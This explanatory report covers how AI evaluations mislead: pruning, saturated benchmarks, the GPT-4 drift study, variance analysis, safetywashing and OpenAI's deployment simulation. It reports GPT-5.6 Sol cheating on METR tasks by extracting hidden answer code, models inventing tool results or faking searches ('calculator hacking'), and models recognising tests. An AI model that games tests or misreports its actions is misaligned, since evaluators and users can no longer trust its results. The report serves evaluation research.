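2. They asked each question in an open format, where the model writes its own answer, and in a multiple-choice format with three wrong options. For multiple choice, they calculated how probable the model found each option and counted the highest as its choice.
3. They kept only the questions that the original model got right in both formats.
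4. They pruned the model and asked those questions again.

A question became *recognition-only* if the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. This happened to 28.1% of the questions overall, with rates of 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The rate for the same model on a second set of questions was 31.9%. On TyDiQA, it was 38.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini.

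Pruning lowered the multiple-choice score only from 90.0% to 86.8%, but it lowered accuracy on open answers from 46.9% to 37.8% on a subset of the questions. A developer who relied on multiple choice would therefore have overestimated how useful the pruned model is, most of all for speakers of languages such as Swahili and Bengali.

Wen and colleagues argue that pruning usually lowers the right answer's rank instead of erasing it. In recognition-only cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the tokens the model might write next, and the model normally writes the one ranked first. When they sampled ten answers per question, the share of questions with at least one right answer was 57.0% before pruning and 56.3% after. As with pass@k, a right answer somewhere among the ten is little help to someone who sees only one and can't tell whether it is right.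 Putting one worked example in the prompt was a more practical remedy, which cut the loss caused by pruning from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic.

Some of the apparent damage may come from the scoring. An open answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. In the researchers' main illustration, the question is when the Azores were discovered, and the reference answer is "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which is true but less precise, and the scoring marked it wrong. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the worked example may have helped partly by showing the model what style of answer to give. The prompts included the passage, so the experiment measures how well a model finds and states an answer more than what it remembers.

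The effect also depends on the model. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8- and 14-billion versions kept their multiple-choice scores while their open answers got worse. In the smaller ones, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as open-answer accuracy, so the damage would have shown up on the usual benchmark. Phi-3-mini is also small but showed a large gap between the two, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Wen and colleagues mainly tested heavy pruning without retraining, on questions with short answers. Lighter compression, or tasks such as summarising and translation, could give different results.

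### Tests with little room left

When two versions both succeed at most of a test, even a large improvement on the rest raises the score only slightly. Suppose that 90% of a test consists of short tasks, which both versions complete 98% of the time, and 10% consists of long tasks, which the old version completes 60% of the time and the new one 85%. Their scores are 94.2% and 96.7%. For a customer who needs long tasks, the upgrade raises the success rate by 25 points, but the test score rises by only 2.5.

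Several widely used benchmarks now have few questions that can reveal a difference between recent models. Before choosing their questions, Xu and Wu tried 30 from each of eleven benchmarks on their three GPT models. They looked for questions that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time, because a question that every model always gets right, or always gets wrong, can't reveal a difference. They found 8 such questions out of 30 in GPQA Diamond and only 2 in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

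METR's time horizon is a task length, not a percentage, but measuring it still requires tasks that the model often fails. METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that point lies beyond the data and METR has to extrapolate. In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite, increasing the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By its February progress report, METR considered even this larger suite nearly saturated.

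The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how unstable the estimate becomes near the top of the range. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three treatments of these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
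|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks, and the middle estimate has an upper limit of more than five working years. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the result depended heavily on a few of the remaining tasks.

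The choice of rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, it is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who needs a proper solution, but it understates Sol's ability if Sol could have solved those tasks honestly. Counting it as success overstates what Sol can do on tasks with no hidden answer to find. Discarding the attempts changes the mix of tasks, and nobody knows how different Sol's success rate would be on the missing ones. The number of disputed attempts may also depend on the wording of prompts and instructions, which METR says can affect how often a model cheats.

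METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures. A larger token budget can reveal progress that a small one hides, but it would not make the estimates robust, because the suite also needs longer tasks that are harder to cheat on.

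### The ChatGPT drift study

A test can also exaggerate a change or reverse its direction. In July 2023, many ChatGPT users suspected that GPT-4 had become worse since its release, and a study seemed to confirm it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions on several tasks. On one task, saying whether a number is prime, accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

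Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on such a test, and one that always answers "composite" would score zero, even though neither checks whether a number is prime. When they tested the models on 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argued that the score had dropped because the model's usual guess had changed, not because its mathematical skill had collapsed.

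Chen and colleagues later revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites. On this set, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a drop about a third as large as the original. The June version classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite, so its score was close to chance.

Equal numbers of primes and composites are still an arbitrary mix. Only about 11% of whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the test, are prime. If the March version did as well on primes in the revised test as in the original, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, compared with nearly 100% for the June version. The gap formula then gives very different comparisons for the same two models:

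| Share of primes | March version | June version | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (original test) | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 points |
| 50% (revised test) | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 points |
| 11% (all whole numbers in the range) | about 73% | about 89% | about +16 points |

The June version looks better in the last row, even though it does little more than answer "composite" every time. Testing on equal numbers of primes and composites reveals this strategy, as does reporting accuracy on each separately, which works for any mix of the two.

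The two balanced tests conflict on whether the March version had any real skill. Narayanan and Kapoor judged all the models about equally bad, while Chen and colleagues measured 84.0% accuracy for the March version. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. About 95% of the composites in the range have such a factor. The March version could tell that 16,450 is even and that 9,175 is divisible by 5, so it did much better on a random selection of composites. It was better than the June version at easy cases, but it could not reliably test for primes.

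The fall to 51.1% also doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Chen and colleagues had asked the models to think step by step, but the June version mostly ignored this, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, accuracy fell from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June, a drop of 8.6 points instead of 32.9. In a second task, counting the numbers in a given interval that have a certain arithmetical property, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the instruction but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it. Most of the decline therefore came from a change in how the model responded to one kind of prompt, though users who kept their old prompts still got worse answers. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor said there was no evidence of lost capability, but that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out.

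The code test had a different flaw. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy programming problems directly to an online judge, which accepted 52% of the March version's solutions and 10% of the June version's. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had penalised this extra text without checking whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text in their revised paper, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%, though with only 50 problems this 18-point gain between versions is uncertain.

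Formatting can also make a new version look more improved than it is. In the same study, an agent that looked up facts on Wikipedia scored 1.2% with the March version of GPT-4 and 37.8% with the June version. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer but written it in a format the agent's software could not read. Some of the 37-point gain therefore probably came from better formatting rather than better research.

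Xu and Wu found a similar effect three years later when they scored IFBench in two ways. Under the strict rule, Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5. Under a looser rule that tolerates minor formatting differences, it scored only 0.04 points lower. The larger gap matters to a company whose software reads the model's output directly. A company whose staff read the replies would find the two versions about equally good at these tasks.

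## How to find out that a factor is missing

Narayanan and Kapoor found the flaw in the ChatGPT drift study by noticing that every number in the test was prime. Evaluators can also look for such flaws systematically:

1. Name the target quantity and list the conditions that might affect it.
2. Vary those conditions, alone and in combination, and measure how much each one contributes to the variation in scores.
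3. Make a change with a known effect and check that the metric responds correctly.
4. Compare scores with outcomes in deployment and check whether the errors follow any condition on the list.
5. Compare scores across many models and look for a common cause.

### Listing the candidates

The gap formula implies that an evaluator can ignore any condition whose mix is the same in the test and in real use. Usage logs make this fairly easy to check, since they record session lengths, the languages people write in and the tools they connect.

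Individual test questions can suggest more candidates for the missing factor. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend looking for questions on which success is weakly or negatively related to success on the rest of the benchmark. If strong models miss a question more often than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong or the format may be confusing. A question that suddenly becomes easy may have leaked into training data. This check can't find a factor that affects every question equally, because no question stands out.

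### Splitting the variation in scores

Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations. An evaluator who can't test them all can start by switching every factor to its deployment setting at once. If the score changes, switching half of them back narrows down the cause. An unchanged score doesn't rule out an effect, because two factors may be cancelling each other out.

With a fuller set of results, evaluators can use *generalizability theory*, a method from psychology that divides the variation in scores among its sources:

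score = overall average + model + question + harness + interactions + noise

Suppose the overall average is 65%, model 1 averages 70% across all harnesses, and harness A averages 70% across all models. If the two effects added up, model 1 would score 70 + 70 − 65 = 75% with harness A. If it scores 80% instead, the extra 5 points are an interaction between the model and the harness. Unlike the harness's main effect, the interaction can change the models' ranking.

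Evaluators also need to run each combination more than once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the theory to benchmarks graded by a language model, points out that with a single run per combination, evaluators can't separate noise from the most complex interaction between factors. The paper uses three runs per combination.

Adding questions reduces only some of the error in a comparison between models. The variances in the table are invented and are in squared percentage points. The last row is the smallest statistically significant difference between two models, calculated as 1.96 × √(2 × total).

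| Source of error | One answer | 100 questions, 1 harness | 1,000 questions, 1 harness | 100 questions, 5 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model × question | 400 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Model × harness | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Noise | 1,200 | 12 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Total | | 25 | 10.6 | 8.2 |
| Smallest detectable difference | | 13.9 points | 9.0 points | 7.9 points |

For each model, 500 answers spread over five harnesses can detect a smaller difference than 1,000 answers from one harness. With one harness, the smallest detectable difference can't fall below 8.3 points, however many questions are added. *Ask Which, Not How Good* derives the same kind of limit for graders, where only adding graders helps. If a customer will always use the same harness, the test needs only that harness.

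*CyclicJudge* (2026) found this pattern in real data. On MT-Bench, differences between the test conversations were the largest source of variation in a single grade, but they mostly averaged out over the whole benchmark. The grading model's leniency or severity did not, and accounted for over 94% of the variance in the benchmark score at the default settings. Noise matters more when someone relies on a single grade. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models graded answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance came from the same question receiving different grades.

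According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging within one test design reduces the error from the choice of questions, the wording of prompts and variation between runs. It doesn't reduce the effect of fixed choices such as temperature or scoring method, so evaluators should report how the result changes when they vary those choices.

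This method can't detect a factor that never varies, because such a factor contributes no variance. The share of variance each factor explains also depends on the test settings. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave agents the same tasks in 41 languages and compared the sequences of tools the agents chose, measuring how much of a model's self-consistency remained when the language changed. Among four large models, the choice of model explained 74.8% of the variation in this measure at a temperature of 0.5, but only 5.7% at a temperature of 0. An evaluator who tested only at 0.5 would have thought the models differed much more in how they handle languages than one who tested only at 0.

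### Making a change with a known effect

A sound metric's score changes when, and only when, evaluators alter something that matters. The benchmarks that missed the warm models' errors failed this test because their scores didn't change when something that mattered did.

For the second check, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) paraphrases the grading model's instructions or adds a typo or a line break to them. Its statistical model gives each graded answer one quality value across all versions of the instructions and lets strictness vary by version, so a consistent difference in grades between versions is an effect of the wording. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) adds a safeguard for tests in which a grader picks the better of two answers. It estimates which answer is better from the other graders' choices, so the grader being tested can't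 influence the standard it is judged against. If all the graders share a bias, however, the standard has it too.

Evaluators should also measure how much results vary when they change nothing. Mukherjee and colleagues ran each task twice in the same language. At a temperature of 0.5, agreement between the two tool sequences averaged between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the model, where 1 means identical. Anyone who assumed a baseline of 1 would have blamed language for differences that occur even when the language stays the same. Sequences from unrelated tasks still had an average agreement of about 0.56.

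One of the researchers' planted changes shows how a metric can move in the wrong direction. Agents often translated a task into English before working on it. When the researchers removed the translation tool, agreement between languages seemed to rise for all four models. But removing the tool also shortened the sequences, and shorter sequences score as more alike. When they compared only sequences of similar length, three of the four models showed lower agreement on four of the six benchmarks.

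A grader that catches a planted fault, such as a wrong date in a summary, may still miss an omitted side effect. Catching planted faults is therefore good evidence only that the grader will catch similar ones.

### A false alarm from an output format

In the same study, GPT-OSS-120B often named the right kind of action in ordinary prose, such as "We will use Translate.", instead of using the required format. The software that extracted tool calls could not read any in 76.4% of the model's runs. Its accuracy was under 2%, which looked like a severe multilingual failure.

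Mukherjee and colleagues then added two worked examples to the prompt and kept the model, settings and tasks the same. Measured accuracy rose 26-fold, while accuracy among the readable outputs barely changed. The reason is clear if the score is written as a product:

measured accuracy = share of outputs the software can read × accuracy on those outputs

For example, if the software can read 3% of the outputs and 60% of those are correct, measured accuracy is 1.8%. If worked examples raise the readable share to 78%, measured accuracy rises to 46.8%, although the model solves the tasks no better than before.

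The original score greatly understated the model's ability. The same fault also gave GPT-OSS the two highest raw scores for consistency between languages, because the metric counted two empty sequences as identical. Without the empty pairs, its headline consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.02.

A company whose software needs the exact format should therefore improve its prompt or parser before switching models. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend reporting the share of unreadable outputs with every score and leaving a model out of the ranking if that share exceeds about 20%.

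A finding can survive checks for faults like these. For the four models that followed the format, the measured effect of language at a temperature of 0.5 grew from 0.063 to 0.086 after corrections. At a temperature of 0, it was 0.207.

### Robustness tests that reward shortcuts

Some benchmarks test whether a model still works on new kinds of data, but the new data may preserve the shortcut that evaluators need to detect. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. It could therefore miss patients who had not yet received treatment.

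ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits, makes this kind of shortcut easy to control. In the example below, one imaginary model chooses labels by colour alone and another by shape alone.

| How often colour indicates the right label | Colour-only model | Shape-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (training data) | 90% | 75% |
| 80% (mild change) | 80% | 75% |
| 10% (reversal) | 10% | 75% |

A robustness test with the mild change ranks the colour-only model first, and only the reversal exposes its weakness. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports the same pattern in experiments with standard training methods, which had high accuracy in the first two settings and poor accuracy in the third.

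Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo turned this into a way to check benchmarks. Researchers often find that models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Many take it as evidence that ordinary training produces robust models. Salaudeen and Koyejo argue that it can instead be a sign of a *misspecified* benchmark, one on which a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well on the new data. Such a benchmark can't distinguish a model that relies on shortcuts from one that doesn't, so it overstates robustness.

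According to Stanford HAI, researchers found the pattern in many datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of robustness tests. They recommend choosing benchmarks without the pattern and warn that averaging results across datasets can hide differences between them.

A misspecified benchmark may still be useful to someone whose own data have the same correlations, since the colour-only model is better when colour gives the right answer 80% of the time. A benchmark without the pattern isn't necessarily good, because random errors in the answer key could also weaken the relationship. The check requires results from several models, and it shows that a shortcut may have gone untested but doesn't identify the shortcut.

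### Comparing scores with outcomes

Deployment records can show whether a benchmark's prediction errors vary with a candidate factor. Suppose a benchmark predicts a 3% failure rate, and records show 3% in short sessions and 9% in long ones. Session length is then a strong candidate for the missing factor. But if people use long sessions mainly for difficult work, the difficulty may be the real cause. Hsu and Arnesen reduce this problem by matching evaluation cases with similar production cases.

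A long list of candidates also produces false alarms. If an evaluator runs independent tests on 20 irrelevant factors, each with a 5% chance of appearing significant, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The evaluator can remove most of these false alarms by looking for patterns in half of the records and checking them in the other half.

In some fields the outcome arrives long after the model's answer. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year. Their measure of agreement considers every pair of lessons. Ignoring ties, it is

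τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Models that agreed more with the expert observers did not match the learning gains any better, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to learning. A developer who checked only against the observers' ratings would have overestimated how well these models identify effective teaching. Combining the models made the problem worse, even when the researchers used only unanimous ratings.

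Hardy and Kim then split the variation in the squared differences between ratings and learning gains, much as in the harness example. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of it, so switching models would have helped little. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models share a bias from similar training data. This is plausible because the models agreed with one another more than with the observers, although the models also read only transcripts while the observers watched videos. The 15% figure is weak evidence for a shared cause in training, because errors in the learning estimates would also affect every model's result for the same lesson.

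### General capability as a hidden common cause

With scores from many models, evaluators can look for a common cause that nobody has varied on purpose. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many safety benchmarks mainly measure general capability. If so, a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which they call *safetywashing*. They tested this in three steps:

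1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This sum captured 70.8% of the total variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
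3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

The correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Developers have used both as measures of alignment with human preferences. The correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 0.798 and 0.615.

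Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena can also be compared with the capability benchmarks themselves. The capability score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in those benchmarks, so a typical one correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. MT-Bench's correlation is nearly that high, and Chatbot Arena's is clearly lower.

A better MT-Bench score therefore tends to overstate progress specific to safety. The score can still be right for measuring how much people like a model's answers, since capability is part of what they like. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good, because random scores would also have one. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation for new safety benchmarks. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy follows reasoning scores, which suggests that the problem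 has persisted.

Test scores can also share a component without sharing a cause. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Discovery*, a textbook chapter on finding structure in test results, describes an alternative in which test items influence one another directly, with no single ability behind them. The two explanations can fit the same data almost equally well. To choose between them, researchers would have to intervene, for example by training one skill and checking which other scores rise.

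### Separating model size from ability

The capability score may itself partly stand in for something else. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that earlier methods confuse a model's size, meaning its number of parameters, with its abilities. Principal component analysis also leaves no room for measurement error, so the quirks of a benchmark end up in the ability estimates. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* gives each its own term:

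capabilities = w × log(model size) + the model's own deviation

score = L × capabilities + benchmark-specific error

Here w is the effect of size on each capability, and L is how strongly each capability affects each benchmark. Before fitting the model, Kearns transforms the scores to allow for lucky guesses and turn the S-shaped relationship between size and accuracy into a straight line.

Kearns used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after an adjustment for model size, so size explained only part of the apparent general ability. In a standard factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, while the structured model had three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%.

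Transforming the scores seems to have broken up the dominant factor, which Kearns attributes to model size. A version with the transformed scores but no size term also produced three main factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size did improve two standard measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity.

The stricter test was to predict results on a task left out of the analysis. Kearns estimated abilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to learn how that task related to those abilities, and then predicted the top 20% of its scores.

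| Method | Average squared error on the top scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if each were equally likely to win any task, the structured model would still win at least 12 about 18% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference came from a single task, and without that task the average errors would be 0.89 and 0.99. The model is a reasonable way to check whether a general ability score mostly reflects size, but it has not been shown to predict new benchmarks better than principal components. All 19 tasks were also multiple-choice, so none could reveal a factor that affects only open-ended work.

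### Factors nobody listed

An evaluator can look for an unlisted factor by adjusting the score for every listed one and comparing the result with the failure rate in deployment. Suppose a system fails 2% of the time in a test, adjusting for session length and language raises the prediction to 3.6%, and users experience 5%. If the 1.4-point gap exceeds the margin of error, either the list is missing a factor or one of the adjustments is wrong. Evaluators can get this kind of evidence by checking their forecasts after release.

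A match between prediction and outcome is weaker evidence that the list of factors is complete, because two unlisted factors can cancel each other out. The production monitor may also miss the same failures as the test. If both count a confident but false medical answer as a success, their failure rates can agree and both be too low.

People who read a random sample of real sessions without a checklist can notice failures that neither the test nor the monitor counts. By the rule of three, a sample of 300 sessions will probably include at least one case of any problem that affects at least 1% of all sessions. The readers must still be able to recognise the problem, which may require a doctor for medical advice or a maintainer for code. Rarer problems need far larger samples, so random reading is practical only for fairly common failures.

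## Forecasting deployed behaviour from real conversations

Real conversations can also serve as the test. In *deployment simulation*, a developer takes conversations that people had with an earlier model and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Because these conversations reflect the proportions of real use, the bracketed terms in the gap formula should be close to zero for any condition that a conversation records, even one nobody thought to list. OpenAI researchers tested the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which first appeared in June 2026.

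### How the forecast works

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in software as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The developer fixes the grading instructions for every kind of misbehaviour, old or new. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
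5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

The researchers replayed only one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were signs of misalignment, such as inventing the results of a tool. The data excluded business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data, so the results may not hold for them.

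For the older models, the researchers made their forecasts after the outcomes were available. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March, then improved their software and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Predicting rises and falls

OpenAI's usual safety test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that earlier models handled badly. It covers nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three upgrades. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common.

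| Actual change in the rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and 54% figures but omits that they cover only the categories both methods share.

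Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model passed every prompt and the test therefore predicted no change. Without those three comparisons, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. Across all 13 comparisons, the two methods disagreed five times, and the simulation was right each time. If the methods were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same method about one time in 16.

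According to the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in 10 of those 12. This is probably the more useful figure for a developer deciding whether to act on a forecast, because before release the developer knows only which changes the simulation forecasts, not which rates will actually change by that much.

### Predicting the rates themselves

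The raw score on deliberately difficult prompts does not show how often users see a failure. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the difficult harassment prompts but produced harassment in 0.06% of real replies. To compare the difficult-prompt scores fairly with the simulation's forecasts, the researchers converted the scores into rates by fitting a line to the results of the three earlier models. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were closer in six of the nine categories. The overall advantage had a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers do not call it confirmatory because they had corrected an error after seeing the outcomes. The line was also a weak baseline because it was fitted to only three points.

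A stronger competitor is the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For each category the researchers scored both forecasts with

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged replies out of N. A lower score means that the forecast made the outcome less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so the study found no overall advantage over assuming the previous model's rates (p = 0.66).

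The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
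| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The scoring rule gives common behaviours the most weight. The simulation's success with tool results almost exactly offset its failure with false facts. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behaviour 21-fold. A developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it more than tripled. The researchers acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

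Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others under every model. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

The simulation is most useful when rates change substantially. It predicted the new rates better than the old rates did in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. For disallowed content, its forecasts were too low in 8 of the 11 categories, which made GPT-5.4 look somewhat safer than it turned out to be.

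### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 replays conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, and r(5.4) for its actual rate. Then

forecast / actual = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first bracket, only the source of the conversations differs, so it measures the error from the conversation mix. In the second, GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, so any difference from its actual rate comes from the replay environment. Suppose the old conversations double the rate and the replay software cuts it to a quarter. The forecast would then be half the actual rate, and fixing only the software would raise it to double the actual rate.

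The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the replay software and the software serving users, which they have since fixed.

Before a new model is released, its developer can replay only the old model's conversations. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misalignment. This is a good sign for the software, but it doesn't test whether Sol's users would have the same conversations as GPT-5.5's users.

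The conversation mix can change even while the model stays the same. When the researchers tracked weekly rates, the median variation within one deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next. A new model made more difference than the passage of time only in the most variable categories. Some of the weekly variation came from OpenAI's changes to the product, such as new system instructions. Because of this variation, an apparent difference between two models can depend on which weeks someone compares. The researchers had sampled from long periods and now think that the most recent conversations might give better forecasts.

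### Checking the forecasts after release

OpenAI has not always managed the fifth step. In April it published forecasts in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and called the method experimental, with "sometimes significant biases". By July it had changed its software so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual rates.

The harassment forecasts show how much such changes matter. The April forecast for GPT-5.5 was about 56 per 100,000 turns, and the July forecast for Sol was 8.6. But when OpenAI replayed both models with the July software, it found no significant difference in harassment between them. Most of the drop must therefore come from the change in measurement, and a reader comparing the two system cards would credit Sol with a large improvement it probably did not make.

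The July forecasts also include some changes that may be due to chance, because OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories.

### How far the model can tell

Models seldom mistake a replayed conversation for a test, which matters because they can behave differently when they recognise one. The researchers compared GPT-5.2's responses to traditional tests and replayed conversations with its real conversations. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then looked for signs that the model thought it was being tested. The middle column gives upper limits, because the simulated rates were all within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

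| Sign of recognition | Traditional tests | Simulated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | at most 14% | 5.4% |
| The model reasons about graders or oversight | 0.84–76% | at most 0.31% | 0.12% |
| The model mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | at most 0.05% | 0.018% |

The traditional tests often had obvious clues that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

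Simulation therefore removes most of the error caused by models recognising tests, at least in chat. Replays can still be inaccurate in other ways, since some underestimated calculator hacking even though the model had little reason to suspect a test.

### Replaying work that uses tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. A developer can't let an unreleased model repeat these on live systems, because it might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, and gave the simulator four aids:

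- the original session, including any service failures;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time;
- a database of past tool calls and their responses;
- read-only access to online services.

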